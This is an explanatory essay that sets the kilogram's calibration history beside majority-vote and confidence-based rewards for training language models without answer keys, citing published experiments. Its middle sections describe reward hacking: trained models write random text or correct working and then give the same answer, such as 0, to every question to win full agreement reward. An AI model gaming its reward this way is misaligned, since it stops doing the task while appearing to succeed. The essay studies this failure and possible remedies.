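NIST had an even clearer warning when it sent its main prototype, K20, to BIPM in 2010, for the first time in about ten years. *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States* (Kubarych and Abbott, 2014) reports that K20 came back with a value 45 µg higher than before. K4, its check standard, followed in 2011 and came back 53 µg higher. Neither cylinder had ever changed so much in so short a time. NIST had not noticed the changes in its own weighings, where K4 and another check standard had stayed within 4 µg of their expected values relative to K20. Kubarych and Abbott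 correctly explained that weighings are comparisons, so they could not reveal a shift that all the cylinders shared.

NIST researchers concluded that the American prototypes had become heavier. The readings fit equally well with a loss of mass in BIPM's standards, but BIPM stood above NIST in the calibration hierarchy, so NIST adopted the new values and advised its most demanding customers to have their standards recalibrated. The paper appeared in March 2014, just after BIPM had finished comparing the official copies with the international prototype. BIPM's later corrections imply that roughly 26 µg of K20's apparent 45 µg gain came from the offset in BIPM's standards. Surface dirt, accumulating at about 1 µg a year, could account for much of the rest.

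In 2015, Alan Steele of Canada's National Research Council objected to a reference to worldwide uniformity in a draft of CCM's advice to national laboratories. He proposed "apparent world-wide uniformity" instead, but the adopted version still has "good uniformity".

### Wear, and the correction of certificates

The working standards that BIPM had used most had lost the most mass, which pointed to wear during weighing. Estefanía de Mirandés of BIPM fitted four models to 546 comparisons made between 1992 and 2013. In the one she selected, mass depends on the number of weighings, with a separate rate of loss for each standard on each of two balances. A later version, in de Mirandés (2016), in *Analysis of BIPM mass data focusing on the period 2010-2016*, has the form

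m(t) = m₀ + γ(t − t₀) + Σ ω_b N_b,

where m₀ is the starting mass, γ a rate of change with time, N_b the number of weighings on balance b, and ω_b the change per weighing on it. The original model fitted best if the wear on one balance, the HK1000, began in 2004. Technicians had modified that balance in July 2004, and the drift nearly stopped around 2010, when it went out of service.

A model of this kind can partly recover the constant missing from the algebra above, because it adds an outside assumption that a standard nobody weighs does not wear. Suppose one standard has been weighed 100 times and another 500, and the second has become 40 µg lighter relative to the first. If wear is proportional to use, the 400 extra weighings removed 40 µg, or 0.1 µg each, so the first standard must have lost 10 µg. The model still could not detect a change that affected used and unused standards equally.

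BIPM might have suspected a shared loss before 2014, and Lars Nielsen of the Danish metrology institute DFM apparently did. Williams asked CCM to recognise Nielsen, whose work had first indicated a possible problem with the mass scale. Richard Davis of BIPM regretted that the work was only then being published. *Improving traceability to the international prototype of the kilogram* (Nielsen, Davis and Barat, 2015) covered the subject in July 2015.

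BIPM used its model to correct the certificates it had issued from 2003 through 2013. It considered the offset before 2003 negligible. PTB's *Information on the correction of measurement values of national prototypes*, a notice from Germany's national metrology institute, puts the corrections at about −4 µg for calibrations in 2003, growing roughly linearly to −35 µg for those in 2013. PTB then offered its customers corrected certificates if their last calibration was no more than five years old, and recommended a new calibration if it was older.

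The 35 µg at the end of the period is a direct measurement, but the figures for the years in between depend on the model. In stating an uncertainty of 3 µg for the corrected values, BIPM assumed that it had chosen the right model. Including the differences between the candidate models would have added about 17 µg to the uncertainty. Martin Milton, BIPM's director, argued against including them because the uncertainty would then have been about as large as the error, suggesting that the error was not significant. Walter Bich of Italy's metrology institute argued more convincingly that the four models came from one family and differed only in details, so the spread between them was a poor guide to how wrong they might all be. His argument justifies leaving out the 17 µg, but nobody knew what figure should replace it.

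Later measurements supported the wear explanation. BIPM found that its results for 2015 and 2016 agreed with the model's predictions to within 1 µg. De Mirandés found that standards 9 and 31, which staff seldom used, were stable, while four that were used more often were still losing mass, mostly on the newer balance that BIPM had used for the 2014 campaign. Standard 650 did not fit this pattern, because it gained a little mass during heavy use in 2014. Since 2015 BIPM has limited how often it uses each standard, under a hierarchy that Stock (2021) outlined in *Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards*.

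BIPM's 35 µg error did not matter to most users. The CIPM, the international committee that supervises BIPM, noted that national laboratories claimed uncertainties of between 28 and 1,850 µg for their 1 kg calibrations (CIPM, 2015). It left the published results of earlier comparisons uncorrected but recommended updating the measurements of the Planck constant, where the error exceeded the 20 µg target. Those experiments used very different methods in different countries, but as Stock pointed out to CCM, they all depended on mass calibrations from BIPM. Any agreement between their results could therefore have come partly from sharing BIPM's error.

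### A standard that was right by definition

Every result from 2014 is relative to the prototype, whose mass was exactly 1 kg by definition until 2019. If the prototype had lost 50 µg of metal, its mass would still have been 1 kg, and the official mass of everything else would have increased.

In the weighing campaigns of the 1940s and around 1990, many of the official copies of the kilogram had gained mass relative to the prototype, at about 50 µg per century. Weighing them against each other could not show whether the copies were gaining mass or the prototype was losing it. At that rate the copies should have gained another 10 µg or so by 2014, but they had changed by only 1 µg. Nobody has convincingly explained the earlier trend or why it stopped.

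The prototype and its copies agreed well in 2014, but comparing them with each other would not have revealed a change common to all seven. The working standards were probably the ones that changed, because their losses grew with the number of weighings. The seven cylinders in the safe and an eighth elsewhere in Paris, all unused for 22 years, kept almost the same masses relative to each other. BIPM would have had to correct its certificates even if the prototype had changed instead, because the prototype defined the kilogram.

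A definition of this kind supplies the missing constant exactly, but it makes it impossible to discover that the reference has moved. A developer who freezes a judge and declares its verdicts to be the standard is in much the same position. The developer can measure how far other judges drift from the frozen one, but those measurements don't show whether the frozen judge's verdicts were any good. An answer key for arithmetic is different, because anyone can recompute the answers and find a mistake in the key.

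BIPM's *Note on the impact of the redefinition of the kilogram* explains that the prototype had a fixed mass, without uncertainty, until May 2019. Its mass is now measured, so it can change, and at first had an uncertainty of 10 µg. In a notice that it has since updated, BIPM (2022) uses a consensus value from independent laboratories to put the mass at 1 kg minus 7 µg, with an uncertainty of 20 µg, which is compatible with no change. We can learn little from this value about the prototype's first 125 years, because metrologists chose the fixed value of the Planck constant to match the prototype at the time of the redefinition.

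## Majority vote as a training reward

When a language model answers a question many times, a vote among its answers works much like BIPM's comparisons among working standards. It shows which answers are out of line, but not an error that most of them share. Developers still use such votes as a training reward, because a model's most common answer is often more accurate than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, set out a simple version of the method:

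1. Software draws a batch of 16 questions, without an answer key.
2. The current model writes 32 solutions to each question.
3. Software extracts the final answer from each solution and finds the most common one.
4. Solutions that end in the most common answer earn a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. The model gets one reinforcement-learning update, and the changed model starts on the next batch.

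Because the update compares each reward with the group's average, the model learns nothing from a question on which all 32 solutions agree. The method needs short final answers that software can compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays.

### When a vote beats a single answer

A vote over many sampled answers to a question nearly always picks the model's most probable answer, even if the model gives that answer less than half the time. For example, if a model gives the right answer 35 per cent of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10 per cent of the time, a large vote is almost always right.

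Majority voting does harm when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. Suppose it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.45, the right one with probability 0.35 and a third answer with probability 0.20. A vote of 32 samples then picks the right answer only about a quarter of the time, and a vote of 320 about 2 per cent of the time. More samples make the result worse because the right answer is less likely to come out ahead by luck.

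The accuracy of a large vote on a set of questions is the share for which the right answer is the most common one. The accuracy of single attempts is the average probability of a right answer. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on seven out of ten questions, and the other three are like the example above, single attempts average 52.5 per cent and the vote gets 70 per cent. The vote still fails on three questions that the model sometimes answers correctly. A reward based on the vote therefore starts with labels that are more accurate than the model's typical answer, but the wrong labels fall on questions where the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

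### How a wrong majority takes over

Training changes the probabilities that decide the next vote. A standard result gives the update that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model:

π_new(a) ∝ π(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Here π(a) is the probability of answer a, r(a) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the update multiplies the majority answer's weight by e, about 2.72, and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example, 0.45 becomes 1.22, and the three weights add up to 1.77. Dividing each weight by 1.77 turns them back into probabilities.

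| Update | Wrong answer | Right answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The average reward is the probability of the majority answer, so it rises from 0.45 to 0.94 while accuracy falls from 0.35 to 0.04. Real updates are much smaller, but they change the probabilities in the same direction. If the right answer had started at 0.45, its probability would have risen to 0.94 by the same arithmetic.

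*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) states the general result as a proposition. If training rewards the most frequent answer among the samples, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up exploiting the reward.

A penalty for moving away from the *starting* model, instead of the current one, can stop this process. In the example, with the same strength (β = 1), the wrong answer's probability would stay at 0.69 however long training continued. Shafayat and colleagues included such a penalty, but with a coefficient of 0.001, far too weak to keep that probability from rising.

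This arithmetic treats each question separately. It predicts that the model would settle on its initial majority answer to each question, so the accuracy of single attempts would rise to that of the initial vote and stop there. Actual runs can do much better or much worse, because training on one question changes the parameters used for all of them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites an experiment by Zuo and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with extra training on mathematics, learned from votes on test questions. The accuracy of its majority answers rose from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent, so the model must have applied something it learned on some questions to others. A bad habit, such as giving the same answer to everything, can spread between questions in the same way.

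### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on recent competition questions that were not in them. At its peak, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy with each collection. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past AIME competitions, it matched the peak accuracy that the same model reached when rewarded for correct answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75 per cent of the final accuracy achieved by rewarding correct answers.

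On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while accuracy kept improving when the reward was based on the true answers. As accuracy fell, the vote reward jumped and the model's outputs moved abruptly away from those of the starting model. By the end, the model was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earns the maximum reward because all 32 answers to a question agree. A similar collapse occurred on MATH once the model had gone through the problems more than twice.

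Models in other runs reached the same end with their reasoning intact, so the random text may not mean that the model had forgotten its mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a vote reward. By update 846, the model worked through a problem about a sucrose solution, reached the correct 68.4 grams and then put 0 in the final answer box. It did the same with a problem about moments of inertia. All the samples agreed on 0, so each earned full reward. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, show a model simplifying a nested fraction to 109/33, adding 109 and 33 to get 142, and answering 0 on the next line.

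In these cases the model had learned to separate its final answer from its reasoning. The vote compares only final answers, so it can't detect this. A developer could detect it easily by reading a few solutions, or by counting how often the same answer appears across unrelated questions. A model that gave a different plausible but wrong answer to each question would be much harder to notice.

The model did not collapse when Shafayat and colleagues trained it on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without answers, and tested it on the same questions. It settled on one answer for nearly every question, the reward levelled off, and accuracy stayed high. This is close to what the arithmetic for separate questions predicts. The researchers suggest that with so few questions, the samples soon agree and the updates stop. In a large collection, the samples continue to disagree on some questions, so training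 keeps pushing the model toward a habit that produces agreement on every question.

### Confidence, entropy and true answers

Some label-free rewards replace the vote with a measure of the model's confidence in the words it writes. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, the word fragments that make up its text. It is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when the model is certain of one. An entropy reward favours solutions with low entropy. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, averaged over the solution.

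Neither reward needs a final answer that software can extract, but both can reinforce errors much as the vote does. In the example, suppose the reward for an answer is the logarithm of its current probability. The wrong answer's probability then rises from 0.45 to 0.55, 0.71 and 0.88 over three updates, more slowly than under the vote. Rewards based on tokens are also easier to exploit, because a repeated phrase is highly predictable. In the fraction example from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, the model trained on entropy repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

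*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares votes and entropy with true answers on mathematics and logic puzzles. The first four rows below are from this paper, and the other four are from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles. All figures are percentages correct.

| Model and training questions | Test | Before | True answers | Vote | Entropy | Self-certainty |
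|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 70.8 | not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B, logic | SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 37.7 | 38.3 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 | not given |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | MATH500 | 72.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | MATH500 | 72.4 | 86.6 | 78.6 | 79.4 | 82.0 |
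| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | MATH500 | 71.2 | 83.6 | 73.4 | 76.6 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DAPO | MATH500 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 42.8 | 44.0 | 42.4 |

On familiar mathematics, label-free rewards improve models almost as much as true answers do. On SynLogic, where the models initially got almost no answers right, label-free rewards produced almost no improvement, while true answers produced a large one. Training Qwen3-8B on the harder DAPO questions instead of MATH raised its score by 4 points with true answers but lowered it by about 1 point with majority votes. Self-certainty did best of the three label-free rewards for Qwen3-8B on DAPO, but left Qwen3-4B worse than it started. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, self-certainty eventually collapsed in every setting, including one where majority vote stayed stable.

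The high mathematics scores are less impressive than they look, because Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B also improved with rewards that carry no information about correctness. Random rewards raised its MATH500 score from 40.8 to 57.5 per cent, more than half the gain from voting, and rewarding *incorrect* answers raised it to 57.0. Random rewards lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 32.5 to 26.8. Much of Qwen's improvement must therefore come from abilities it already had, which many kinds of training can apparently bring out.

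Qwen2.5-7B's training data may also have included the test questions. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 per cent of each MATH500 question, it completed the rest word for word 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. They argue that familiarity with a type of task matters more than leaked questions. They also tested Qwen on puzzles about invented mathematical operations and found no sign of leakage. Training with majority-vote rewards raised its score on these puzzles from 27.2 to 56.4 per cent, but random rewards also raised it to 53.6 per cent. The result is therefore better evidence that Qwen already had the ability than that the votes taught it anything.

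### Why wrong votes can still teach

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, from October 2026, makes the best case that not every wrong vote does damage, contrary to what the calculation for a single question suggests. An update combines the effects of many questions, and the paper estimates that a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. The damage therefore depends on whether the mistakes on different questions push the parameters in a common direction.

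A hundred arrows of equal length that point in random directions add up to an arrow only about ten times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, the total is a hundred times as long. Suppose the corrections from true answers share a direction and the errors from wrong votes don't. The errors then shrink relative to the corrections as the batch grows, in proportion to 1/√B for a batch of B questions. If the errors do share a direction, their relative size never falls below

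ε (s_e/s_g) √(ρ_e/ρ_g),

where ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of an error and of a true correction, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely the errors, and the corrections, align across questions.

The researchers measured the alignment by computing two updates on the same solutions, one using votes and the other using true answers. After correcting for the choice of questions, they found that the two updates pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, in five Qwen and Llama models. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The vote-based update still made a correct answer more likely on 82 per cent of them, because the effect of the other questions outweighed that of the wrong label.

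They then flipped some of the rewards based on the true answers, using the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Flipping 20 per cent at random left the direction of the expected update unchanged. But when they flipped the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct solutions wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the cosine similarity with the true update fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When they flipped 31 per cent by this rule, the similarity was negative, so the update was making the model worse.

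Rahman and colleagues found something similar over longer runs. They replaced the true answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answers, which are the labels a mistaken vote would supply. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong. Llama models began to do worse at 50 per cent. On mathematics, their training reward rose almost as fast with wrong labels as with right ones, so they were probably memorising the labels.

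These results explain the early gains better than they explain the collapse. The training runs in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cover about 20 updates, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used much smaller batches and saw the decline begin after 400 or more. Even in the short runs, vote rewards raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 74.7 to only 77.2 per cent, while true answers raised it to 84.5 per cent. There were also early signs of drift. The share of solutions that the vote accepted exceeded the share that were correct by 9 points at the start of the vote-trained run and by 15 points at the end. Errors from successive updates accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

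If a model answers 0 to everything, its errors share a direction, so averaging over a large batch would not remove them. The account therefore fits the collapse, but it doesn't predict when unrelated mistakes will be replaced by a shared one.

### Loosening the self-confirming loop

Most of the proposed remedies make the labels depend less on the current model's answers. The simplest is to take the majority vote once, before training, and store the results as labels. When Shafayat and colleagues did this, training stayed stable and performed about as well as voting at every step. Many of the stored labels are wrong and are never corrected, but a model that answers 0 to every question is now rewarded only where the stored label is 0.

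*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, however, reports that stored labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the improvement that true answers would give. The two findings may reflect different time spans, with fresh labels better for any one update and stored labels safer over hundreds of updates.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried a compromise, in which a slowly changing copy of the model does the voting. After each update, this "teacher" moves about 1 per cent of the way towards the current model's parameters early in training, and progressively less later. Training was stable on both MATH and DAPO. With this method, Qwen3-8B trained on DAPO scored 80.6 per cent on MATH500, compared with 78.0 when the teacher never changed and 78.6 with ordinary voting. The method slows the feedback loop but doesn't remove it, because the teacher would eventually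 acquire any flaw that persisted in the trained model.

The same researchers also had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrase every question, and used the majority answer to each version as the label for the other. A model that responds to incidental wording will often answer the two versions differently, which makes false agreement less likely. Training was stable on MATH but collapsed on DAPO. The researchers suggest that MATH questions may be easier to rephrase in varied ways. Rephrasing also doesn't prevent a model from getting full reward by answering 0 to both versions.

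Any method that compares answers has that weakness, including panels of different judges if the judges share a habit. The method in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* also uses the reasoning. At each step of a solution, software checks which of the sampled final answers the model rates most likely. A solution gets a higher reward if its steps favour its own final answer early and consistently. A solution that works out 142 and then writes 0 should score badly, as long as some other sample answered 142. Once every sample answers 0, the method has no alternative to compare with. On MATH-500, it scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points higher than voting in tests on three models, although its rewards stayed accurate for longer during training.

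Shafayat and colleagues also showed that a developer can stop training before accuracy falls. They set aside 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 questions, with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those questions peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same point. This works because the true answers bring back a reference that training can't change, though only to decide when to stop.

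### Which models and questions hold up

The model's existing ability on the type of question seems to matter most. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only the version of Qwen with extra mathematical training kept improving under a vote reward, on both mathematics and science. The general Qwen and Llama models failed, sometimes after a temporary gain. These results fit the requirement that the right answer usually gets the most votes, as does the failure on SynLogic, where the right answer was rarely among the samples.

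Accuracy at the start is only part of the explanation. Rahman and colleagues used a language model to check whether each solution's reasoning supported its final answer. On mathematics, Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, and its solutions were more varied than Qwen's. Variety alone therefore doesn't protect a model. A model that can get high rewards without reasoning properly probably loses less reward when it stops reasoning.

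They tested this by preparing a small Llama model in different ways before the vote-based training. When they first trained it on 43,500 worked mathematics solutions, the vote reward produced real gains, and adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the gains larger. Training on the same 43,500 questions with only the final solutions and no reasoning did not work. The researchers had kept only worked solutions with correct final answers, so the label-free stage succeeded partly because an earlier stage had used answers known to be correct.

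Training on easier questions also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the easiest third of the DAPO dataset for three full passes without a collapse. It did about as well as a model trained on the full dataset with true answers. They identified easy questions either by how often the starting model was right, which requires an answer key, or by how often its samples agreed, which does not. Both methods worked here, but selecting by agreement would also keep questions on which a model is confidently wrong.

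## The kilogram after 2019: averaging independent laboratories

The samples in a majority vote all come from one model, and BIPM's working standards were all cylinders of one alloy that wore in much the same way. Metrologists have had better measurements to average since 20 May 2019, when the kilogram was redefined in terms of a constant of nature. Laboratories in different countries can now each determine a mass with their own equipment, without relying on anyone else's metal cylinder.

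Independent laboratories' results don't yet agree well enough for each country to issue its own kilogram. Davidson and Stock (2021) explain in *Beginning of a new phase of the dissemination of the kilogram* that the experiments available in 2017 would have produced kilograms differing by up to 70 µg. Laboratories therefore use an average of the results, the *consensus value*, until the disagreement shrinks.

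### From a constant to a mass

The Planck constant, h, relates the energy of a photon to its frequency. The unit of h, the joule second, equals one kilogram metre squared per second. Other constants already fixed the metre and the second, so setting h at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds determines the size of the kilogram. Scientists, who used to measure h with the help of the prototype's mass, now use h to measure masses, including the prototype's. CCM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kilogram in the SI* (2021) describes two ways of doing this.

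The first is the Kibble balance, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. A current I flows through a coil with wire length l in a magnetic field B, and the operators adjust it until the force on the coil balances a mass m under gravity g:

m g = I B l.

The field and the wire length are hard to measure accurately, so a second step removes them. The operators move the same coil through the same field at speed v and measure the voltage U that this generates:

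U = v B l.

Dividing the first equation by the second eliminates B l and gives

m g v = I U.

The Planck constant, h, enters through the electrical measurement. One quantum effect provides voltages equal to a frequency f times h/2e, where e is the charge of an electron, and another provides a resistance of h/e². Electrical power is voltage squared divided by resistance, so e cancels and the power is f²h/4, apart from a known numerical factor. The mass then depends only on h and on frequencies, a speed and the local strength of gravity, all of which a laboratory can measure.

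The second method is to count atoms. Technicians grow a crystal of almost pure silicon-28 and polish it into a nearly perfect sphere, about 94 millimetres across. The atoms form a repeating pattern of tiny cubes with side a, and each cube contains eight atoms. A sphere of volume V therefore has

N = 8V/a³

atoms, or about 2 × 10²⁵. Other experiments have measured the ratio of a silicon atom's mass to h very accurately, so fixing h gives the mass of one atom, and multiplying by N gives the mass of the crystal. Laboratories separately measure the thin layers of oxide and dirt on the surface and add their mass.

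### Why a balance and a sphere are a useful pair

A badly aligned coil will spoil a Kibble balance's result but has no effect on a count of atoms. An error in the silicon spacing a affects only the count. If a is wrong by one part in 100 million, the sphere's calculated mass is wrong by three parts in 100 million, or 30 µg, because the formula cubes a. Every sphere's mass calculated from that value will be wrong by the same amount, so comparing spheres with each other will not reveal the error, but comparing them with Kibble balances can.

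In the earlier formula u² = σ²/n + τ², τ is the uncertainty from shared error. Adding a different method reduces τ because an error that once affected every member of the group now affects only some of them.

Laboratories that use the same method are less independent than they look. At a meeting in October 2022, David Newell of NIST pointed out that only one institute, Italy's INRIM, had ever determined the lattice spacing of silicon (CCM, 2022). *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição et al., 2026) reports that Taiwan's CMS/ITRI took its sphere's volume, lattice spacing and average atomic mass from PTB, the German institute, and measured only the surface layers itself. PTB and Japan's NMIJ used spheres from the same international project.

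According to the same report, PTB discovered that its analysis of X-ray measurements had underestimated the oxygen on its spheres. The correction added about 15 µg to each of its two reference spheres, so weighing one against the other would not have revealed the error. PTB's results in the two previous international comparisons had been similarly affected.

Kibble balances did give some warning. When the published results are combined by method, the silicon spheres gave lower values than the electrical balances by about 28 µg in 2019, 33 µg in 2021 and 13 µg in the latest comparison, which used PTB's corrected analysis. Each gap has an uncertainty of about 15 µg, so the first two were suspicious but not conclusive, and the third is consistent with the methods agreeing.

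### How laboratories compare their kilograms

Metrologists call this kind of exercise a *key comparison*. Ten institutes took part in the latest one. Six had Kibble balances, China's NIM had a close relative called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. Stock and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Each laboratory uses its experiment to determine the mass of one or two of its own 1 kg standards.
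2. It weighs them against another stable mass at home, then sends them to BIPM.
3. BIPM's staff weigh the visiting standards against each other and against a reference cylinder, which they have calibrated with BIPM's working standards.
4. When the standards return, each laboratory repeats the weighing from step 2. If a mass has changed, BIPM corrects for half the change, since nobody knows when it happened.
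5. For each laboratory, BIPM subtracts the mass based on its working standards from the mass the laboratory reported.
6. BIPM combines these differences into a weighted mean, the *reference value* of the comparison.

The staff collected 468 mass differences in step 3. The weighing added only about 1.5 µg of uncertainty for most standards, while the laboratories' own experiments had uncertainties of 12 to 54 µg, so nearly all the disagreement comes from those experiments.

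If x_i is laboratory i's difference from BIPM and u_i is its stated uncertainty, the weighted mean is

x̄ = Σ w_i x_i / Σ w_i, with w_i = 1/u_i².

A laboratory with an uncertainty of 12 µg therefore counts nine times as much as one with 36 µg. The result was −10.7 µg, with an uncertainty of 6.4 µg. Canada's National Research Council (NRC), NIST and PTB each had 20 to 30 per cent of the total weight. The calculation excluded CMS/ITRI because Taiwan is not a full member of BIPM, not because the laboratory's result depended on PTB's data.

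The size of a laboratory's deviation from the mean says little until we know how accurate the laboratory claims to be. The uncertainty of the deviation is

√(u_i² − u_x̄²),

where u_x̄ is the uncertainty of the mean. The formula subtracts this term because the laboratory's own result has already pulled the mean towards it. By convention, a deviation of up to twice this uncertainty counts as agreement.

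| Laboratory | Method | Difference from BIPM (µg) | Stated uncertainty (µg) | Deviation from the mean (µg) | Allowed deviation (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, Canada | Kibble balance | +9.5 | 11.8 | +20.2 | 19.8 |
| NIST, United States | Kibble balance | −15.0 | 13.5 | −4.3 | 23.6 |
| PTB, Germany | Silicon sphere | −18.5 | 13.7 | −7.8 | 24.1 |
| NMIJ, Japan | Silicon sphere | −21.5 | 21.0 | −10.7 | 40.1 |
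| METAS, Switzerland | Kibble balance | −51.1 | 54.1 | −40.4 | 107.5 |

METAS was twice as far from the mean as NRC, but it was well within its allowance, while NRC was slightly outside its own. A laboratory that halves its stated uncertainty without improving its experiment quadruples its weight and pulls the mean towards its own result. But it also narrows its allowance and is more likely to fail, which discourages laboratories from overstating their precision. Participants must also have published a detailed uncertainty calculation in a peer-reviewed journal. A panel of language-model judges that weighted each verdict by the judge's stated confidence would need similar safeguards.

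BIPM also tests the whole set by dividing each deviation by the laboratory's uncertainty, squaring each ratio and adding up the squares. The total was 5.5, far below the cut-off of 16.9. This test is easy to pass when several laboratories state large uncertainties. In 2019 the set passed even though the two most precise results, from NRC and PTB, contradicted each other.

NIM sent two standards, and their differences from BIPM's values were 195 µg apart. Neither laboratory could explain this, so they agreed to withdraw the odd result before the calculation. That was reasonable, since NIM's other standard had given an ordinary result, but it meant discarding a measurement because it disagreed, without finding out what had gone wrong.

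### The consensus value of 2026

CCM (2019) set the rules for turning these comparisons into a kilogram that everyone can use. The consensus value is the simple average of the three latest reference values, relative to the mass unit that BIPM's working standards maintain, which still represents the old prototype. Stock and Davidson (2026), in *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*, give the results for the comparisons that began in 2019, 2021 and 2024, which average

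(−18.8 − 15.2 − 10.7)/3 = −14.9 µg.

The previous consensus value was −7 µg, so adopting this average would have changed it by −7.9 µg. CCM's rules call for reviewing each change and, if necessary, limiting it to 5 µg per kilogram. The task group applied the limit and adopted −12 µg. From 1 March 2026, an object with a mass of exactly 1 kg according to the prototype has a mass of 1 kg minus 12 µg.

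The official uncertainty is 20 µg, although the calculated uncertainty of the average of the three results is only 4.7 µg. The CCM chose the larger figure in advance, as typical of a mature experiment, and stressed that averaging was meant to deal with disagreement, not to reduce the uncertainty. This seems wise, because the smaller figure is calculated as if the three results were independent, but most of the same laboratories took part each time, and PTB's surface error affected at least two of the comparisons.

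| In force from | Results in the average (µg) | Average (µg) | Adopted value (µg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0, +12.4, −18.8 | −2.1 | −2 |
| March 2023 | +12.4, −18.8, −15.2 | −7.2 | −7 |
| March 2026 | −18.8, −15.2, −10.7 | −14.9 | −12 |

The 0 in the first row is BIPM's 2014 calibration against the prototype, and the +12.4 is from a 2016 trial comparison. The newest result, −10.7, is closer to zero than the two before it, but the average moved further from zero because the 2016 result dropped out. If the next comparison also gives −10.7, the average will be −12.2, almost exactly the value the task group has already adopted.

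The limit probably did little harm this time, since it moved the value 2.9 µg away from the average but closer to the latest measurement. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) justifies the limit as protection against changes in the experiments and in the group of participants, both of which do change. South Korea's KRISS took part in 2019 but not in the next two comparisons, while France, Switzerland and Turkey joined in 2021. NIST halved its uncertainty between the last two comparisons, which roughly quadrupled its weight relative to a laboratory that had not improved.

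Each change also makes work for calibration laboratories. NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour* tells top-level laboratories to recalibrate their standards or adjust the reported values. The adjustment is 12, 10 or 5 µg, depending on whether the last calibration relied on the prototype, the 2021 value or the 2023 value. The best calibrations available to ordinary customers in 2022 had uncertainties of about 50 µg, so few people would benefit from larger and more frequent corrections.

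The 5 µg limit on each step would do much more harm if the consensus value were badly wrong. Correcting an error of 35 µg, as large as the one BIPM found in 2014, would take seven steps. With a comparison every three years, metrologists would knowingly issue inaccurate calibrations for nearly two decades. The task group could waive the limit, since the rules only require a review, but it would then need to distinguish a real error from a temporary shift in the results.

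The kilogram and the "teacher" in majority-vote training both change in small steps. The kilogram is adjusted towards repeated measurements of a fixed constant, whereas the teacher is adjusted towards the model being trained.

### The metal cylinders that link the comparisons

Averaging results from 2019, 2021 and 2024 makes sense only if all three use the same reference. BIPM's platinum-iridium working standards provide it, since the laboratories' experiments can't when the aim is to find out how much they vary. Stock and colleagues write that BIPM's mass unit has to be "stable, but not accurate" for this purpose. A constant error in the unit would shift every laboratory's difference equally and would cancel when BIPM applied the consensus value.

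Averaging would not cancel a drift in the working standards. If they had lost 30 µg between 2021 and 2024 without anyone noticing, BIPM would have assigned every visiting standard 30 µg too much. The latest result would have been −40.7 µg instead of −10.7 µg, and the average would have been −24.9 µg.

To guard against this, BIPM divides its 12 working standards into three levels:

- Three standards for *exceptional use* come out once every five years. Staff clean and wash them first, to restore the mass they had in the 2014 calibration against the prototype.
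- Three standards for *limited use* come out once a year. Staff recalibrate them every five years against the exceptional-use standards.
- Six standards for *current use* do the everyday work of calibrating other countries' kilograms. Staff calibrate them once a year against the limited-use standards.

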